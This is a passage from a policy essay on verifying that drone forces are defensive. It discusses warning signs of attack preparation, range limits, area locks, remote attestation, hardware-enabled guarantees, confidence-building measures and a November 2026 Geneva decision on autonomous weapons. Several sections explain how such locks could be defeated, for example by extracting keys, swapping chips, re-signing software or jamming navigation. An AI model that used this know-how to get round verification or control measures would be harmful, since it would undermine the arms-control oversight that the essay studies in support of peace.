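| Exercises | Well if troops practice river crossings and long supply lines | Months if the practice is regular, days or less if the exercise covers an attack |
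| Basing | Moderately, since moving drones forward also protects border towns | Hours to days |
| Troop numbers | Well for an invasion, poorly for raids | Days for a small land grab, weeks for a large invasion |

Fuel and bridging equipment are the best evidence because an invader needs them much more than a defender does, as with Gorbachev's river-crossing units. Weapons stockpiles are easier to misread. A thousand long-range drones might be more threatening than a million short-range ones, which might be sensible preparation for a long defense.

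Trucks are a weak point for verification. Vaynman and Volpe put motor vehicles in the dead zone too and found no agreement limiting them between 1885 and 2020. A treaty capping trucks would interfere with the whole economy, so a neighbor would have to watch where military trucks gather instead of counting all the trucks the country owns.

The Vienna Document, a set of commitments among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, already requires a state to give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops. But the state does not have to give advance notice if the troops themselves get none, so a government can call a surprise exercise and use it to assemble an invasion force without breaking these commitments.

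Even clear signs of preparation don't show whether a state has decided to attack. Russia's buildup around Ukraine was visible for months before February 2022, yet several European governments still doubted that Russia would attack. These signs would also have been little help against Operation Spider's Web, which looked like ordinary commercial traffic until the drones took off.

### Range limits and fixed launchers

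The simplest technical commitment is a limit on how much energy a drone can carry. A hypothetical drone with a 200-watt-hour battery that uses 10 watt-hours per kilometer can fly 20 kilometers. Inspectors can pick a drone at random and fly it until the battery runs out, which shows everyone present how far that drone can go without revealing anything about its software.

In wartime a crew could fit a larger battery, perhaps within minutes. A sealed compartment and an airframe too weak for the extra weight would slow the swap, but neither would stop a carrier drone or a truck from bringing the weapon closer to its target. Governments have used range limits before. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. A similar limit on short-range drones is only a possibility.

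Fixed launchers suit interceptor missiles and larger drones. If a launcher sits in concrete and draws power from a buried cable, a neighbor can see from satellite images that it has not moved. In wartime, engineers might need days to remove it and put it on a truck. The images do not show whether the owner has hidden mobile launchers elsewhere. Such fixed launchers already exist, but they would not restrain the use of small drones that a soldier can launch from a field. They also give an enemy fixed targets, so a defender would need many more launch sites than weapons.

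### Area locks

An area lock is software that stops a drone from flying or firing outside a chosen zone. Civilian versions have kept drones away from airports for years. In January 2025 the Chinese manufacturer DJI used an update to its flight apps to replace its strict no-fly zones in the United States with warnings. A general staff could remove a military lock just as easily, so inspectors who saw the lock work in a test flight could not be sure it would still work the next day.

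Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a stricter lock for AI chips. A chip would shut down unless it could show that it was close enough to an approved "landmark" server. One way to check this is to time the chip's reply to a message. Radio signals travel about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the distance in kilometers is at most

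300 × *t* / 2

If a chip replies to a server within 0.2 milliseconds, it is no more than 30 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. A slow reply can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. But an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could use it in another device near the server, which would reply in the chip's place.

On a drone, this kind of lock would prove the restraint to whoever ran the server. The owner could disable the lock by replacing the chip or, if he controlled the server, by driving it across the border. Aarne and Petrie propose such locks for AI chips in general, and using them on military drones would be a further step.

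### Signed software and remote attestation

Remote attestation is a way for a computer to prove which software it is running without showing the code. On a drone, it could work as follows:

1. The government signs an approved version of the software with a secret digital key, and the drone's security chip refuses to load anything without that signature.
2. When the drone starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if any part of the program changes.
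3. An inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the fingerprint together with that number, so the drone cannot reuse an old answer.
4. The inspector compares the fingerprint with the approved one.

If the inspector trusts the chip, he knows that the drone was running the approved version at that moment, but he can't tell whether that version is defensive unless someone he trusts has examined it. The drone's maps and target lists may also be stored in separate files, and changing those could be enough to send it across the border. The fingerprint would have to cover these files too, but then every routine change of orders would look like a possible violation.

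The owner can end the arrangement in wartime by signing new software or by installing a different computer. Commercial servers and phones already have attestation, but Aarne and Petrie note that their manufacturers design security for much lower stakes, often in a hurry to beat competitors, so a rival army would have reason to doubt that security.

### Hardware-enabled guarantees

Aarne and Petrie go further and propose "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees." A separate "guarantee processor" would sit next to the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure, and the device would disable itself if anyone tampered with it. The processor could either report what the chip was doing or enforce rules on what it could do.

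A processor that only reports would let its owner prove to another government that it was keeping a commitment, but the owner could switch off the reports at any moment. Aarne and Petrie think this could still be stable if both sides want the reports to continue and each can stop its own when the other does. A processor that enforces rules could also hold its owner to a commitment in the future, because it would accept new rules only if all the participating governments, or a large majority, had signed them.

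Aarne and Petrie suggest that such hardware could one day verify that a drone is "configured for defense-only." If a language model controlled the drone, developers might train the model to distinguish attack from defense and to refuse to take part in an attack. They call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report. They also ask which strikes on an enemy's territory would still count as defensive. Advocates and critics of non-offensive defense disagreed about the same question in the 1980s, and training a model cannot settle it when the two governments disagree.

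A more basic difficulty is that an army could replace the restricted chip with an ordinary one in wartime. The whole system is still a proposal, and Aarne and Petrie do not yet know how to prevent such a swap or how a rival could check the installation without learning too much about the drone. They also doubt that a chip could easily detect whether it was controlling a drone at all, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

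Both governments would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in every thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Two rival blocs could also each build a security processor. Every device would contain both processors and lock down if their outputs did not match. This would make a secret backdoor in one processor less useful, but one bloc's faulty processor could stop the other bloc's drone.

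### Locks that an enemy could exploit

If a defender can remove the lock on its drones, the lock gives a rival little reassurance in a crisis, when the defender has the most reason to remove it. But a lock the defender cannot remove may help an invader, who might find a hidden flaw in it and disable thousands of drones at once.

An area lock works only if the drone knows its position, but armies routinely jam satellite navigation or send false signals. The designer must decide what the drone does when it can't determine where it is. If it keeps working, its owner can defeat the lock by blocking the drone's antenna. If it stops, an invader can shut down the defense by jamming the drones' navigation or by sending false signals that place them across the border. If the lock depends on landmark servers, the invader can also shut down the defense by bombing them.

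Non-offensive defense eases the problem in one respect. A lock that reliably blocked only flights across the border would do little to weaken a defense-only army, because its drones would still work at home. The danger is that the lock could fail and disable the drones at home too.

Permanent locks have another risk. Aarne and Petrie describe a case in which one state secretly finds a way around the rules built into everyone's hardware. It could then block any change to those rules and remain the only state free of them. They think agreements based on reporting may be more stable, because once one side is caught cheating, the other can abandon the restrictions immediately. They were writing about a race to develop AI, but the point also applies to drones.

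A possible compromise is a lock with a delay. The owner could order the lock removed at any time, but the drone would alert the neighbor at once and the lock would stay on for three days, giving the neighbor time to disperse its forces. The delay would be useful only if replacing the drone's computer took about as long as waiting.

Aarne and Petrie also mention commitments that bind for a limited time. For example, two governments could lock their drones for a week while they negotiated. They would have to renew the lock well before it expired, because otherwise each would have reason to fear an attack in the first minutes after the deadline.

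### Confidence-building measures for military AI

Some agreements leave weapons as they are and try to make their use more predictable. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, including a promise not to simulate attacks on each other. Neighbors with autonomous patrols could similarly agree on a signal that means "turn back" and keep a line open so that either side can quickly explain that a drone has malfunctioned.

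Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that an autonomous system guarding a border might mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire. Neighboring states could tell each other how they test their border systems without handing over the software, though even a list of failed tests might help an enemy.

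A rule about behavior is often easy to check. If two countries agree to keep armed drones at least 5 kilometers from their border in peacetime, each can use its own radar to see whether the other complies. Neither has to admit inspectors, which is the main attraction of Vaynman and Volpe's advice. However, the rule gives very little warning of an attack, because a drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour covers 5 kilometers in three minutes.

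Governments' broader commitments are harder to check. More than 50 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. It calls for careful testing, oversight by senior officials and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it is not binding and has no inspections. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, also without a means of verification. These measures might prevent accidents, but they do little to show that a country could not attack if it wanted to.

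### The Geneva decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028. The members will decide only after that whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

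The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers AI weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that Russia rejected the word "negotiate," so the experts will instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument." CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributed the weaker agreement to opposition from big arms producers.

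Most governments wanted more than the compromise. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward," while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

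Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might do little for non-offensive defense, because the debate is mostly about whether people control the use of force. The ICRC wants "meaningful human control," and Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Neither demand depends on whose territory the weapon is on. An army could meet both and still invade its neighbor with drones that human pilots steer to their targets.

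A rule on human control could even affect defensive weapons more than offensive ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that critics of the American definition of autonomous weapons think it is broad enough to include naval mines, which advocates of non-offensive defense favored. The researchers propose requiring extra oversight for weapons that depend on modern AI and help decide whether to use lethal force. That is a sensible way to look for dangerous errors, but it too treats attack and defense alike.

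Human control is also hard to verify. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that an attack drone may switch between waiting for a person's approval and acting on its own, depending on the mission. An inspector who sees a pilot's console can confirm that human control is possible, but not that the army will use it when the enemy jams the radio link.

Aarne and Petrie's "defense-only" guarantee is the only proposal discussed here that would limit offensive use itself. They also suggest that states could agree not to build up huge drone forces, which would limit the means of attack without having to define what counts as an attack. The UN Charter already forbids aggression with any weapon, so diplomats have some reason to leave offensive use out of a weapons treaty. But the Charter does not help a government find out in advance whether its neighbor is preparing to attack.

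### Two neighbors with drone networks

Suppose countries A and B each have 10,000 drones that can fly 20 kilometers, and neither has a large army. Each wants to show that its drone network is defensive. Both governments want peace, but neither is sure that the other does.

Rival states could start with an agreement that covers the number and type of their drones and the factories that make them, and that bans carrier drones and longer-range models. If each side had 10,000 drones, it could keep 1,000 near the border to protect its towns and the rest at least 30 kilometers back. Both sides could also announce exercises, let observers attend them, and let inspectors visit fuel and bridging depots.

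Inspectors would then draw 50 of the 10,000 drones at random, fly them until their batteries ran out and check their software fingerprints. If the owner has altered a share *c* of the drones, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*

The table applies this to a sample of 50. The middle row uses the number of drones that Ukraine launched in Operation Spider's Web.

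| Altered drones among 10,000 | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.5% |
| 117 | About 45% |
| 10 | About 5% |

Sampling is therefore good at detecting a large conversion but poor at detecting preparations for a single daring strike. It also cannot detect undeclared drones. Inspectors could look for those by comparing the declared numbers with factories' output and their purchases of motors and batteries, but civilian drones use many of the same parts.

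Inspections also conflict with the no-target principle. If A reveals where it keeps its drones, B learns what to hit in a surprise attack. A could instead give B a list of serial numbers and promise to bring any 50 drones B picks to a neutral airfield within two days. A's depots would stay secret, but A would have time to restore the approved software, and B could not check that the 9,000 drones were 30 kilometers from the border. The test would still be useful for checking motors and airframes, which are harder to change in two days.

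The distance rule gives only a short warning in any case. If each truck carries 30 drones, as in Spider's Web, moving 9,000 takes 300 truckloads, which A could manage in a night. The troops needed to occupy B would take longer to assemble and be much harder to hide. B could therefore be fairly confident that A was not about to invade, but less confident that A could not raid its border towns. It could not rule out a small attack with drones already hidden in B's territory.

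In a crisis, A might refuse an inspection because it was planning an attack, or because it feared that the inspectors were looking for targets. The two governments could make a refusal less ambiguous by agreeing in peacetime on how many extra inspections each may demand when tension rises, and how soon the other must comply. A refusal would then be a clear breach, though still not proof that A was planning an attack.

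B can hold back without being certain that it won't be attacked. In the earlier model of first strikes, B gains by attacking only if it puts the chance of being attacked above a threshold. If that threshold is 20%, a refused inspection might be enough to raise B's estimate above it. If B has dispersed its forces so well that the threshold is 60%, it could wait even if it thought an attack was slightly more likely than not.
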